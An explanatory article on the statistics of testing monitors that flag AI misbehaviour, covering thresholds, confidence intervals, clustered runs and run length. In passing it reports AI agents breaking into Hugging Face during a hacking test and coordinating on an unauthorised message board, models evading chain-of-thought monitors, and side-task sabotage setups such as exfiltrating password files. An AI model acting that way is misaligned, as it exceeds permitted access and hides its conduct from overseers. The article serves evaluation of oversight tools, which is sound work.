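# Stopping rules and sample size in tests of monitors that detect AI misbehaviour

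## What a monitor test measures and where it can stop

A monitor is software that reads what an AI system does and scores it for signs of misbehaviour. It may be a prompted second language model, a probe (a small classifier that works on the system's internal activations) or a set of hand-written rules. Some monitors see only the system's actions and final answer. Others also see its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this access made monitoring substantially more effective in almost every setting.

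Developers have started to rely on these monitors. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, from August 2026, says the company is extending chain-of-thought monitoring, with the goal of covering every workload in which a model has tools. It adds that the present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But that claim is made in hindsight about a single incident. An evaluator needs many cases to estimate how often a monitor catches misbehaviour and how often it raises a false alarm.

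### One test from start to finish

The unit of a monitor test is the run. A run is one complete attempt by the AI system at one task, and its written record is the transcript. The evaluator needs misbehaving runs, in which the target misbehaviour took place, and benign runs, in which it did not. Suppose there are 50 misbehaving runs and 200 benign ones.

Sorting runs into these two groups requires a label that does not depend on the monitor, since otherwise the monitor would be graded against its own verdicts. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses automatic checks where a tool call, its result or a change in the environment is enough to decide the label, and a language-model judge where the action needs interpretation. The judge is given the request and the tool calls but not the agent's hidden reasoning. This restriction is useful if the monitor under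 test does read the reasoning, because a misleading passage could otherwise lead the judge and the monitor to make the same mistake, which the test would then not count as an error.

Testers can get cleaner labels, though in a more artificial setting, by inserting the misbehaviour themselves. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote a simulated customer-support desk and a script that handles every case correctly, then changed one step at a time (for instance, giving a refund without the eligibility check) and replayed the edited run. This gave 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, all with exact labels. But, as Mohammadi acknowledges, the mix of scripted faults does not resemble the mix that a real agent produces.

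Next the monitor scores each transcript. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) prompts the monitor for a number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certainty that the agent did something unacceptable and 50 means complete uncertainty. The prompt also calls for precise scores rather than multiples of five or ten. If a monitor only ever gave scores of 20, 50 or 80, the evaluator would have very few thresholds to choose from.

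That line is the threshold, the score above which the monitor's output counts as an alarm. The usual method, which *Back to Basics* (2026) sets out formally, is to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α and find the threshold q that achieves it on benign runs. The result of the test is then the share of misbehaving runs whose score s lies above q:

$$\text{detection rate} = \Pr(s > q \mid \text{misbehaving}), \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(s > q \mid \text{benign}) \le \alpha$$

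In the example, an evaluator who can tolerate 5% false alarms ranks the 200 benign scores and sets the threshold just below the ten highest. If 46 of the 50 misbehaving runs score above it, the monitor has a measured detection rate of 92% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The threshold is also a noisy estimate, because it is set from a sample of benign scores.

The detection rate, also called sensitivity, recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) reports the miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of benign runs in which the monitor raises at least one alarm.

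### Why a detection rate means little alone

A monitor can reach a detection rate of 100% by flagging everything, and one of the monitors that Mohammadi tested flagged almost everything. The table gives the results for four of these monitors on the same 400 runs. The last column is the detection rate multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Product |
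|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 66.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, sees only request and final reply | 61.3% | 33% | 0.41 |
| Same model, sees and checks every step | 85.7% | 0% | 0.86 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, sees and checks every step | 99.0% | 100% | 0.00 |

The 8-billion-parameter model has the best detection rate in the table and is worthless as a monitor.

The product in the last column is g-mean squared. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) uses it as the main measure, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released code for it. It is zero for a monitor that flags everything or nothing. A monitor that flags runs at random with probability f scores f(1 − f), which is at most 0.25, so scores around 0.25 or below are suspect.

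Combining the detection rate and the false alarm rate into one number, g-mean squared, loses information. A monitor with 90% detection and 20% false alarms scores 0.72, and so does one with 73% detection and 1% false alarms. If the AI misbehaves in 100 of every 10,000 runs, the first monitor catches 17 more of those runs but raises about 1,980 false alarms, against 99 for the second. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many people are available to read alarms. G-mean squared doesn't account for this, so it can summarise the two rates but not replace them.

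A monitor can flag many faulty runs without detecting the faults. Mohammadi compared each faulty run with the clean run it came from. Four of the six fault types leave the agent's final reply unchanged, so the model that saw only the request and the reply had the same input for both runs and cannot have detected these faults. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type, because it tended to flag certain kinds of case whether or not they were faulty. Its flag rate on clean runs ranged from 0% to 76% across scenarios, a spread that the overall false-alarm rate of 33% does not show. The benign runs in a test should therefore come from the same tasks as the misbehaving ones, preferably in matched pairs.

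The same prompt flagged only 20% to 26% of those faults when Mohammadi reran it on a newer version of the software that serves the model. So a test result applies to a monitor with a particular prompt, model and serving software, and upgrading any of them is a reason to test again.

### Instructed and unprompted misbehaviour

A monitor test needs runs in which the AI system misbehaves, and these are scarce. Testers can instruct the system to misbehave, typically by giving it a harmful side task along with its ordinary work, or they can give it ordinary tasks and wait for it to misbehave unprompted, as the agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

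Instructed runs are easy to produce in large numbers, but they mostly show what a system can do on request. When OpenAI warned in September 2026 that models of its GPT-6 Astra class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors, it noted that the findings came largely from evaluations in which it had told the model to do so. Runs in which a model misbehaves unprompted are closer to what a deployed monitor will face, but there may be very few of them. OpenAI expects their number to fall as alignment improves, which would leave tests that rely on them with less to measure.

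With either kind, the label must record whether the act took place, because an agent told to misbehave may fail or refuse. Suppose an agent is told to copy a password file to an outside server in 100 runs. It does so in 70 runs, tries and fails in 10, and refuses in 20. The monitor flags 63 of the completed copies, 6 of the failed attempts and 2 of the refusals. The same monitor's detection rate then depends on which runs the evaluator labels as misbehaviour. It is 71% if all 100 runs count because of the instruction, 86% (69 of 80) if attempts and completed copies count, and 90% (63 of 70) if only completed copies count.

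Published tests differ on whether an attempt is enough to count as misbehaviour. *Back to Basics* labels a run by whether the agent pursued a malicious side task. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* counts a run as unsafe only if the agent executed a violating action, so a proposed or blocked action does not count. The stricter definition can be checked, but it makes failed attempts awkward to classify. If the evaluator labels the 10 failed copies benign, 6 sensible flags become false alarms. It is better to report failed attempts as a separate group.

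The same paper also excludes runs whose labels remain unresolved from its rate of unsafe runs. That is reasonable, but in a monitor test the ambiguous runs may well be the hardest for the monitor, and excluding them would then raise the measured detection rate. Reporting the number of excluded runs lets readers judge how much this could matter.

### What 46 out of 50 can support

The monitor in the earlier example flagged 46 of 50 misbehaving runs. In another 50 runs from the same source, it might have flagged 43 or 48. This part assumes that the runs are independent and that the monitor has the same chance of flagging each one. The number of flags then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin.

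A confidence interval turns the count into a range of plausible true rates. For 46 out of 50, the exact 95% interval runs from 81% to 98%. The 95% means that if many evaluators each ran such a test and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Intervals are especially useful when the count is zero. Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter model raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs when it checked every step, but the 95% interval reaches 3.6%, so 100 runs are too few to rule out a rate that high. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of real traffic were faulty, all alarms would be genuine at the observed rates, but only 55% would be if the true false-alarm rate were 3.6%.

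At the other extreme, Guan and colleagues withhold some kinds of result when there are fewer than three positive instances to detect. Three is a low minimum, because even a monitor that flags all three misbehaving runs has a 95% interval for its detection rate that starts at 29%.

Evaluators often want to check a particular claim, for example that the monitor detects more than 80% of misbehaving runs. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the claim is false, here taking the true rate to be exactly 80%. If the monitor flags 46 of 50 misbehaving runs, the p-value is 0.018, so a monitor with a true rate of 80% would rarely do so well. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the true rate is 80%.

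To decide whether to accept the claim, the evaluator needs a cut-off. Suppose the rule is to accept it at 45 flags or more. The test can then be wrong about the monitor in two ways, both separate from the monitor's own misses and false alarms.

The evaluator can accept the claim when it is false, which statisticians call a type I error. If the monitor's true rate is 80%, the probability of this error is 4.8%. The usual cut-off is 45 because it is the lowest that keeps this probability under the conventional 5%.

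The evaluator can also make a type II error, which is failing to accept the claim for a monitor that meets it. The probability of this error depends on the monitor's true rate. It is 3.8% if the true rate is 95%, but 38% if the true rate is 90%, even though 90% is well above the claim. Failing to confirm the claim in 50 runs is therefore weak evidence that the monitor is bad.

### Ending a run and ending the collection

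These figures depend on two separate decisions about stopping. The run horizon is the point at which each run ends, measured in steps, tokens or time. The stopping rule determines when the evaluator stops collecting runs.

The stopping rule determines how precisely the test estimates the detection rate, because more runs give a narrower interval and fewer type II errors. It also determines whether the stated error rates are correct. The p-value of 0.018 assumes that the evaluator settled on 50 runs beforehand. If the evaluator had instead checked the results every ten runs, ready to stop as soon as they were good enough, the monitor would have had several chances to pass by luck, and the real type I error rate would be higher than the calculated one.

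How long each run is allowed to last changes what the test estimates. Misbehaviour can begin late in a run, and some of it appears only after the system has run out of legitimate options, so a test with short runs will miss it. OpenAI found that the longer its agents could work, the more likely they were to probe the limits of their test environment and eventually join the unauthorised message board they used to coordinate.

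In an invented example, an agent works for 200 steps in deployment. In 4% of runs it misbehaves crudely within the first 50 steps, and the monitor catches 90% of these runs. In another 16% it misbehaves later and more subtly, and the monitor catches 60%. The detection rate in deployment is therefore (4 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.6) / 20, or 66%.

Suppose an evaluator tests the monitor on runs that end at step 50. About 2,500 runs yield 100 misbehaving ones, of which the monitor flags about 90, with a 95% interval from 82% to 95%. Collecting a hundred times as many runs would yield 10,000 misbehaving ones and shrink the interval to between 89.4% and 90.6%, but this would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. The true figure of 66% lies outside both intervals because both tests measure only how well the monitor catches misbehaviour in the first 50 steps. Both also count runs that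 would have misbehaved later as benign.

By contrast, 250 runs of the full 200 steps would give around 50 misbehaving runs and 33 flags. The interval is wide, from 51% to 79%, but it contains the correct value. These runs would also use fewer steps, 50,000 in total compared with 125,000 for the 2,500 short runs.

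## How many runs a monitor test needs

Once the runs are long enough to include the misbehaviour being tested for, the number of runs determines how precisely the test measures the monitor's performance. A few hundred misbehaving runs are often enough to estimate a detection rate, but estimating a low false-alarm rate can take thousands of benign runs. The test needs more of both if the runs come from only a few tasks.

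### The interval for a detection rate

If a monitor flags a share p of n misbehaving runs, the usual approximate 95% interval for its detection rate is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution (the bell curve), which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for language-model evaluations in general.

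METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the best monitors caught around 80% to 90% of misbehaving runs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If a monitor catches 80% of 50 misbehaving runs, the standard error is 5.7 points and the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 11 points, which covers almost the whole gap between a mediocre monitor and an excellent one. With 400 runs, the interval narrows to plus or minus 4 points.

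| Measured detection rate | 50 runs | 100 runs | 200 runs | 400 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±13.9 | ±9.8 | ±6.9 | ±4.9 | ±3.1 |
| 80% | ±11.1 | ±7.8 | ±5.5 | ±3.9 | ±2.5 |
| 95% | ±6.0 | ±4.3 | ±3.0 | ±2.1 | ±1.4 |

Because n sits under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many runs. At 80%, an interval of plus or minus 2 points needs about 1,540 misbehaving runs and one of plus or minus 1 point needs about 6,150. Few evaluators have that many. The width is greatest at 50%, so someone with no idea what the detection rate will be can plan with the top row. (Choosing between two stated rates, say 80% and 90%, is a different calculation, since it also depends on the tolerable type I and type II errors.)

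### Rates near 0% and 100%

The formula fails for very good monitors. If a monitor flags all 50 misbehaving runs, then p(1 − p) is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, even though 50 runs can't prove that a monitor is perfect. If it flags 48, the interval runs from 90.6% to 101.4%.

There are two reasons for this. The normal curve is symmetric, but a true rate of 88% can easily produce a measured rate of 96%, while a true rate of 104% is impossible. The formula also uses the measured rate to calculate the standard error, so a lucky result makes the uncertainty look smaller as well as raising the measured rate.

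The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids the normal curve and works from the binomial distribution. It leaves out a true rate only if a count as high as the observed one, or a count as low, would have a probability below 2.5% at that rate. The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve but calculates the standard error at each candidate true rate instead of at the measured one. With z = 1.96, this gives

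$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Flags in 50 misbehaving runs | Normal formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 68.9% to 91.1% | 67.0% to 88.8% | 66.3% to 90.0% |
| 48 | 90.6% to 101.4% | 86.5% to 98.9% | 86.3% to 99.5% |
| 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Miller's calculation relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the normal curve when the sample is large. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with known true rates. At 100 items, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian one that starts from a uniform prior, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary.

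The exact interval's extra width is an advantage for a safety claim, because its errors are on the cautious side. But the two intervals differ by about a percentage point in the table, and either is much better than the normal formula near 100%.

Bootstrapping does not avoid this problem. It redraws the observed runs at random many times, with replacement, and measures how much the rate varies. If the monitor flagged all 50 runs, every redrawn sample also consists of 50 flags, so the interval again has no width. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, and Arawjo's software package reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

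### Why benign runs are often the bottleneck

A test usually needs many more benign runs than misbehaving ones, even though each misbehaving run is harder to obtain. This is because a usable monitor flags a far smaller share of benign runs than of misbehaving ones, and rarer events take more runs to measure.

If a company's agents complete 100,000 benign runs a day, a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean 5,000 false alarms daily, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 100. The company would probably want to know how the monitor performs at the lower rate. METR concluded that prompted monitors can be useful where people have time to review some false alarms, but have a lot of room for improvement where only very few are acceptable.

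At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it takes about 10,000 benign runs to see ten false alarms. Even ten give only a rough estimate of the rate, because the exact 95% interval for a count of ten is 4.8 to 18.4, which corresponds to a rate between 0.05% and 0.18%.

The 200 benign runs in the earlier example are far too few for this purpose. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% has an 82% chance of raising no alarm in 200 runs, and a monitor with a rate of 1% still has a 13% chance. Seeing no alarms therefore does little to distinguish the two, although the second would produce ten times as many false alarms to review. The 200 scores are also too few to set a threshold for a rate of 0.1%. If a single benign run scores above the threshold, the measured rate is already 0.5%, so for any lower rate the evaluator has to guess how far above the highest benign score to set the threshold.

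Ordinary traffic is an easy source of runs, but it may contain real misbehaviour. If one run in a thousand does, and the monitor catches it, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% will look like 0.2% until someone reads the flagged transcripts. Tests with long runs need more resources, particularly when the monitor can raise an alarm at any step, because the evaluator has to calibrate such a monitor over whole runs.

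### When the test finds no misses

Suppose a monitor flags every one of n misbehaving runs. If its true miss rate is q, the probability of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of q at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0 \;\Rightarrow\; q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − q) ≈ −q for small q. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

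Finding no misses in 50 runs is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%, and finding none in 20 runs is compatible with a rate of up to about 14%. For 50 flags out of 50, the table above gives a detection rate of at least 92.9% instead of 94%, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% at each end, which replaces the 3 in the rule with 3.7. One miss raises the 3 to 4.7, and two misses raise it to 6.3. So 300 runs support a miss rate below 1% if there are no misses, and below 1.6% if there is one.

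Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same bound to red-team tests, in which evaluators try to make a model produce harmful output. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%. The same calculation works for monitors if misses or false alarms are counted instead of harmful outputs.

Kaur also calculates how many independent trials a test needs for a clean result, one with no failures, to be informative by two standards. The first requires that a system with the stated failure rate have less than a 5% chance of producing a clean result. The second requires that a clean result shift the odds tenfold in favour of a failure rate half the stated one.

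| Failure rate | Trials for under 5% chance of a clean result | Trials for a tenfold shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |

The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate. A clean result in 520 runs, meaning no failures, multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For 0.1% against 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, which is almost no evidence. Kaur concludes that clean results on ordinary test sets can support claims about common failures, but that below some failure rate no test set of practical size is large enough.

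A good monitor can also easily fail a zero-miss requirement. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit in the first row, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a miss. An evaluator who wants such monitors to pass has to allow some misses and collect more runs.

Harder test cases can partly replace additional runs. Kaur's general formula depends on the gap between how often a bad system would fail the test and how often a good one would. Suppose that weak monitors miss a certain kind of run 90% of the time and good monitors miss it 10% of the time. A flag on one such run then multiplies the odds that the monitor is good by nine. Kaur calculates that a passive test comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. But someone must first measure the two miss rates on reference monitors whose quality is already known. A detection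 rate on hand-picked hard cases is also a poor guide to the rate in deployment.

As with runs that end too early, none of these bounds covers misbehaviour that the test never included.

### A threshold that depends on six runs

Several of these problems combine in METR's monitorability evaluation of January 2026, an early prototype. METR gave AI agents a main task and, in some runs, a side task to complete without alerting a monitor. The monitor received the main task and the transcript, but not the instructions for the side task. It returned a probability that the agent had pursued something other than the main task.

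The six main tasks, such as looking up an election result or completing a machine-learning exercise, would take a person between two minutes and several hours. The nine side tasks ranged from about ten seconds to two hours. METR's main measure was the share of runs in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor did not flag it. This differs from the miss rate because the denominator includes runs in which the agent failed the side task. METR also reported results for the successful runs alone.

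For each agent-monitor pair, METR set the threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on benign runs, which have only a main task. It chose 5% partly because a lower rate would have required many more of these runs. Even at 5%, with about 120 benign runs, roughly six determine the threshold.

When runs are independent and no scores are tied, the true false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution (Noonan, 2026, *The Exceedance Design Effect*), so the size of this noise is easy to calculate. If the threshold is the sixth-highest score from 120 benign runs, 95% of that distribution lies between 1.9% and 9.5%. An evaluator who aims for 5% may therefore get a monitor that raises nearly twice as many false alarms as intended, or fewer than half as many. With 1,000 benign runs, the range narrows to 3.7–6.4%.

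An error in the threshold also changes the detection rate, and the change can be large if many misbehaving runs score close to the threshold. METR measured this by bootstrapping. When it kept the threshold fixed, the 95% intervals for the share of misbehaving runs that went uncaught were between 0 and about 10 percentage points wide. When it recalculated the threshold for every redrawn sample, some intervals became much wider, up to about 50 points. The zero-width intervals are also suspect, because bootstrapping produces them whenever a monitor catches all the runs or none.

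An evaluator who sets a threshold on a small benign sample and then treats that threshold as exact can publish a confidence interval several times too narrow. Recalculating the threshold inside the bootstrap, as METR did, at least makes the problem visible. Testing the chosen threshold on a second set of benign runs is also useful, but it only measures the error in the threshold and does not remove it.

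METR gave a score of zero to transcripts that were too long for the monitor to read, so the monitor could never flag them. This affected 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7% for DeepSeek R1 and less than 4% for the other monitors. If the unreadable runs were spread evenly between misbehaving and benign runs, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not have detected more than 77% of misbehaving runs. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate across all benign runs would also give a 6.5% rate among the benign runs it could read.

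Scoring unreadable transcripts as zero is reasonable if the monitor would be deployed in that form, since it would raise no alarm on them. But it is an unfair measure of the monitor's judgement. METR also reported results for only the runs that every monitor could process, but these are shorter and, METR suspects, easier to monitor. The best solution is to report the share of unreadable transcripts separately, or to split long transcripts into pieces, which METR was working on.

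METR looked for a relationship between the length of a task and how often agents got past the monitor, and found no convincing trend. This is weak evidence that there is no relationship, because with one data point for each of the six main tasks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, or 0.67 with nine side tasks. METR attributed the lack of a convincing trend to limitations of its set-up, including the small number of tasks.

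The published figures have also changed. METR first reported that monitors caught GPT-5 in 92% of runs when they could read its reasoning and 39% when they could not. It corrected these figures to 88% and 30% within the month, and to 80% and 52% in July 2026. The apparent benefit of seeing the reasoning therefore went from 53 percentage points to 58 and then to 28. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR had only summaries of the reasoning, and the July figures are 78% and 72%. All these percentages are averages over strong and weak monitors. The evaluation's summary still gives the old benefit of over 50 points for GPT-5. Confidence intervals don't account for mistakes of this kind. Releasing the scores and code with the results makes such mistakes easier to find.

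### Runs of the same task resemble each other

The calculations so far treat runs as independent, but runs of the same task are not. A monitor that detects a particular act of sabotage in one run will probably detect it in the next, so ten attempts at one task provide less evidence than ten independent runs. METR's bootstrap resampled individual runs, so its intervals do not directly include the uncertainty from the choice of those nine side tasks.

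Statisticians call each group of related runs a cluster. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two runs from the same task, where a result is 1 for a flag and 0 for a miss. It is 0 if the task makes no difference and 1 if all runs of a task turn out alike. For m runs of one task, each with variance σ², the variance of the total number of flags is

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

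The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

A test with 200 misbehaving runs, ten from each of 20 tasks, and a within-task correlation ρ of 0.3 has a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Its effective sample size is therefore 200 / 3.7, or about 54. At a detection rate of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 11 points, compared with 5.5 for 200 independent runs. Here, a ρ of 0.3 means that detection rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 22 points, which is plausible if some acts are blatant and others subtle.

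Design effects of this size occur in real evaluations. Miller examined a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which is a design effect of about nine.

Ignoring clustering is especially misleading when the test finds no misses. If a monitor flags all 300 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate. But if the runs come from ten tasks and every run of a task has the same outcome, the test has only ten independent observations, and the bound is 26%.

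Correlation between runs of the same task also makes thresholds less precise. The relevant correlation is in whether two benign runs of the same task fall on the same side of the threshold, and Noonan shows that the correlation between their scores can be a poor guide to this. In one of Noonan's examples, about 1,000 sentences from whole documents were equivalent to 217 independent ones for a cut-off at the median and 621 for a cut-off at the 95th percentile. If METR's 120 benign runs were spread evenly over six main tasks, a correlation of only 0.1 at the threshold would reduce their effective number to 41.

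The effective sample size is useful for planning but should not be used to calculate the final interval. The exact interval requires a whole number of independent runs, and Kaur advises against using an effective size for it. Kaur instead suggests a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own detection rate and those rates follow a beta distribution. Bowyer and colleagues found that with small samples, even standard errors adjusted for clustering gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian version of such a model gave intervals with the right coverage.

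Reports also need to specify whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

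### New tasks or more repeats

An evaluator who has run 20 tasks ten times each and can do another 200 runs could repeat the old tasks or write 20 new ones and run each ten times. If the correlation between runs of the same task (ρ) is 0.3, the repeats raise the effective sample size from 54 to 60, and the new tasks raise it to 108.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Effective runs (ρ = 0.3) |
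|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 60 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 108 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 154 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Repeating runs on the same 20 tasks cannot raise the effective sample size above 20/ρ, which is 67 here. Miller reaches the same conclusion by splitting the variance into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers. Repeats reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited repeats would cut it by two thirds.

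New tasks do cost more, since someone has to write them, check them and define the misbehaviour. If a new task costs as much as C runs, the most precise test for a given budget has about

$$m = \sqrt{C\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

runs per task. With ρ = 0.3 and C = 20, this comes to about seven. With ρ = 0.05 it comes to about twenty, because the tasks are then so similar in difficulty that repeats are almost as informative as new ones. A small pilot can give a rough value of ρ, though with only a few tasks the estimate will be unreliable.

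Repeats are necessary when the analysis needs a separate estimate for each task. OpenAI runs some problems several times with and without a change meant to induce a behaviour, and excludes those in which the change did not make the behaviour more frequent. With few runs, this filter can miss problems it should exclude. If the behaviour occurs in 20% of runs either way and there are five runs of each kind, it will still appear more frequent with the change 34% of the time. The problem then stays in the test, and the monitor's score partly depends on detecting an effect that does not exist.

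## How the end of a run changes the measured detection rate

These sample sizes are based on the assumption that each run lasts long enough. If a run ends early, the agent may not have misbehaved yet, or it may have done so without leaving enough evidence to trigger an alarm. A longer run gives the monitor more chances to catch the agent, but also more chances to raise a false alarm and more text in which to miss something. The length of a run can therefore raise or lower the measured detection rate.

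### The same monitor at two horizons

Suppose an agent starts to misbehave at step 40, and a monitor scores every step. Each later step has a 5% chance of a true alarm, meaning one caused by the misbehaviour. Every step of any run also has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm. All alarms are independent of each other.

If the run ends at step 60, the monitor has 20 chances to catch the agent and misses all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. It therefore detects 64% of these runs after onset. If the run ends at step 100, it has 60 chances and detects 95%. For a horizon of H steps, the two rates are

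$$\text{detection after onset} = 1 - 0.95^{H-40}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = 1 - 0.998^{H}$$

| Run ends at step | Detection after onset | False-alarm rate of benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 64% | 11% |
| 80 | 87% | 15% |
| 100 | 95% | 18% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 33% |

Two evaluators could publish 64% and 95% for the same monitor and the same agent, and both would have done the arithmetic correctly.

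The example assumes that evidence appears as soon as the misbehaviour begins, but it often appears later. An agent might loosen an access rule at step 40, which looks like routine work, and start copying the exposed data at step 71. If the monitor has no evidence before step 71, it detects none of these runs in a test that ends at step 60 and 79% of them in a test that ends at step 100.

Assuming that steps are independent also overstates detection in long runs. A monitor that overlooks an act at one step will probably overlook it at the next, because the act is subtle or the monitor doesn't recognise it as harmful. Suppose the chance of a true alarm is 9% per step in half of the runs and 1% in the other half. The average is still 5%, but detection is now 52% at step 20 and 72% at step 60, because most of the later alarms would come in runs that the monitor has already flagged. An evaluator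 who has only measured the first 20 steps after onset can't easily distinguish this case from a 5% chance in every run, and so shouldn't extrapolate to step 60.

An alarm raised before the misbehaviour starts should not count as a detection. In the original example, the monitor raises a false alarm during the first 40 steps in 7.7% of misbehaving runs. If the evaluator counts any alarm in the run as a detection, the detection rate at step 60 rises from 64% to 68%. The inflation can be much larger. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and He, 2026) found that over three-quarters of one rule-based monitor's alerts came before any violation.

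### Resetting the threshold

The longer runs in the table have a better detection rate partly because they allow more false alarms. For a fair comparison, the evaluator has to hold the false-alarm rate of a whole run constant. Keeping it at 5% requires a per-step rate of at most 0.085% when runs end at step 60, and at most 0.051% when they end at step 100. Both are well below the original 0.2%, so the evaluator has to raise the threshold, which also eliminates some true alarms.

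The number of detections lost depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of benign and misbehaving steps follow two bell curves of the same width. If the monitor flags 0.2% of benign steps and 5% of misbehaving steps, the centres of the curves are 1.23 standard deviations apart, and the number lost can be calculated from that distance.

| With a 5% false-alarm rate per run | Ends at step 60 | Ends at step 100 |
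|---|---|---|
| Chance of a true alarm per step | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Detection if the misbehaviour continues to the end | 44% | 71% |
| Detection if the misbehaviour stops at step 60 | 44% | 33% |

The longer horizon is still better if the agent keeps misbehaving. If the agent stops misbehaving at step 60, the last 40 steps contain nothing to detect but can produce false alarms, so the evaluator has to raise the threshold, which lowers the detection rate. A brief act is therefore harder to catch in a long run than in a short one, even for a monitor that reads every step equally well.

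The evaluator can set the threshold without using the bell curves. They can take the highest score in each benign run and set the threshold from those scores, as *E-valuator* (2025) does for runs of varying length. The benign runs must be as long as the runs in deployment, because a threshold set on 60-step runs would be too low for 100-step runs.

Late steps may also differ in kind from early ones. *ConfGuard* (2026) tests a monitor for language-model agents that plan machine maintenance, with a target of wrongly rejecting at most 5% of clean data. One way of setting the thresholds met this target on average for simulated machines whose records stopped early, but wrongly rejected an average of 9.8% for machines followed until they failed. These rates are shares of each machine's data, so the larger number of readings does not explain the difference. If something similar happens with AI agents,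 for example because their work gets messier near a deadline, the false-alarm rate will climb faster than it would at the constant 0.2%.

To see the effect of the horizon without repeating runs, evaluators can run everything to full length once, then score the first 60 steps, the first 80 and so on, with a separate threshold for each. If the monitor judges whole transcripts, they have to rerun it on each shortened version. This method shows how the monitor would have scored an unfinished run, but not how the agent would have behaved under a 60-step limit, because an agent told about the limit may start its side task earlier or drop it.

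### Runs that end before onset

Agents don't all start misbehaving at the same step. Suppose an evaluator instructs an agent to misbehave in 100 runs, and it starts at step 40 in half of them and at step 80 in the other half. The monitor again has a 5% chance of a true alarm at each step after onset. This example leaves out false alarms for simplicity.

| Which runs count as misbehaving | Ends at step 60 | Ends at step 100 |
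|---|---|---|
| All 100 instructed runs | 32% | 80% |
| Runs in which misbehaviour has begun | 64% | 80% |

At step 60, the monitor has flagged 32 runs. If the evaluator labels runs by the agent's instructions, the other 68 count as misses, although in 50 of them the agent had done nothing wrong yet. The monitor therefore looks very poor, mostly because the agent is slow to misbehave.

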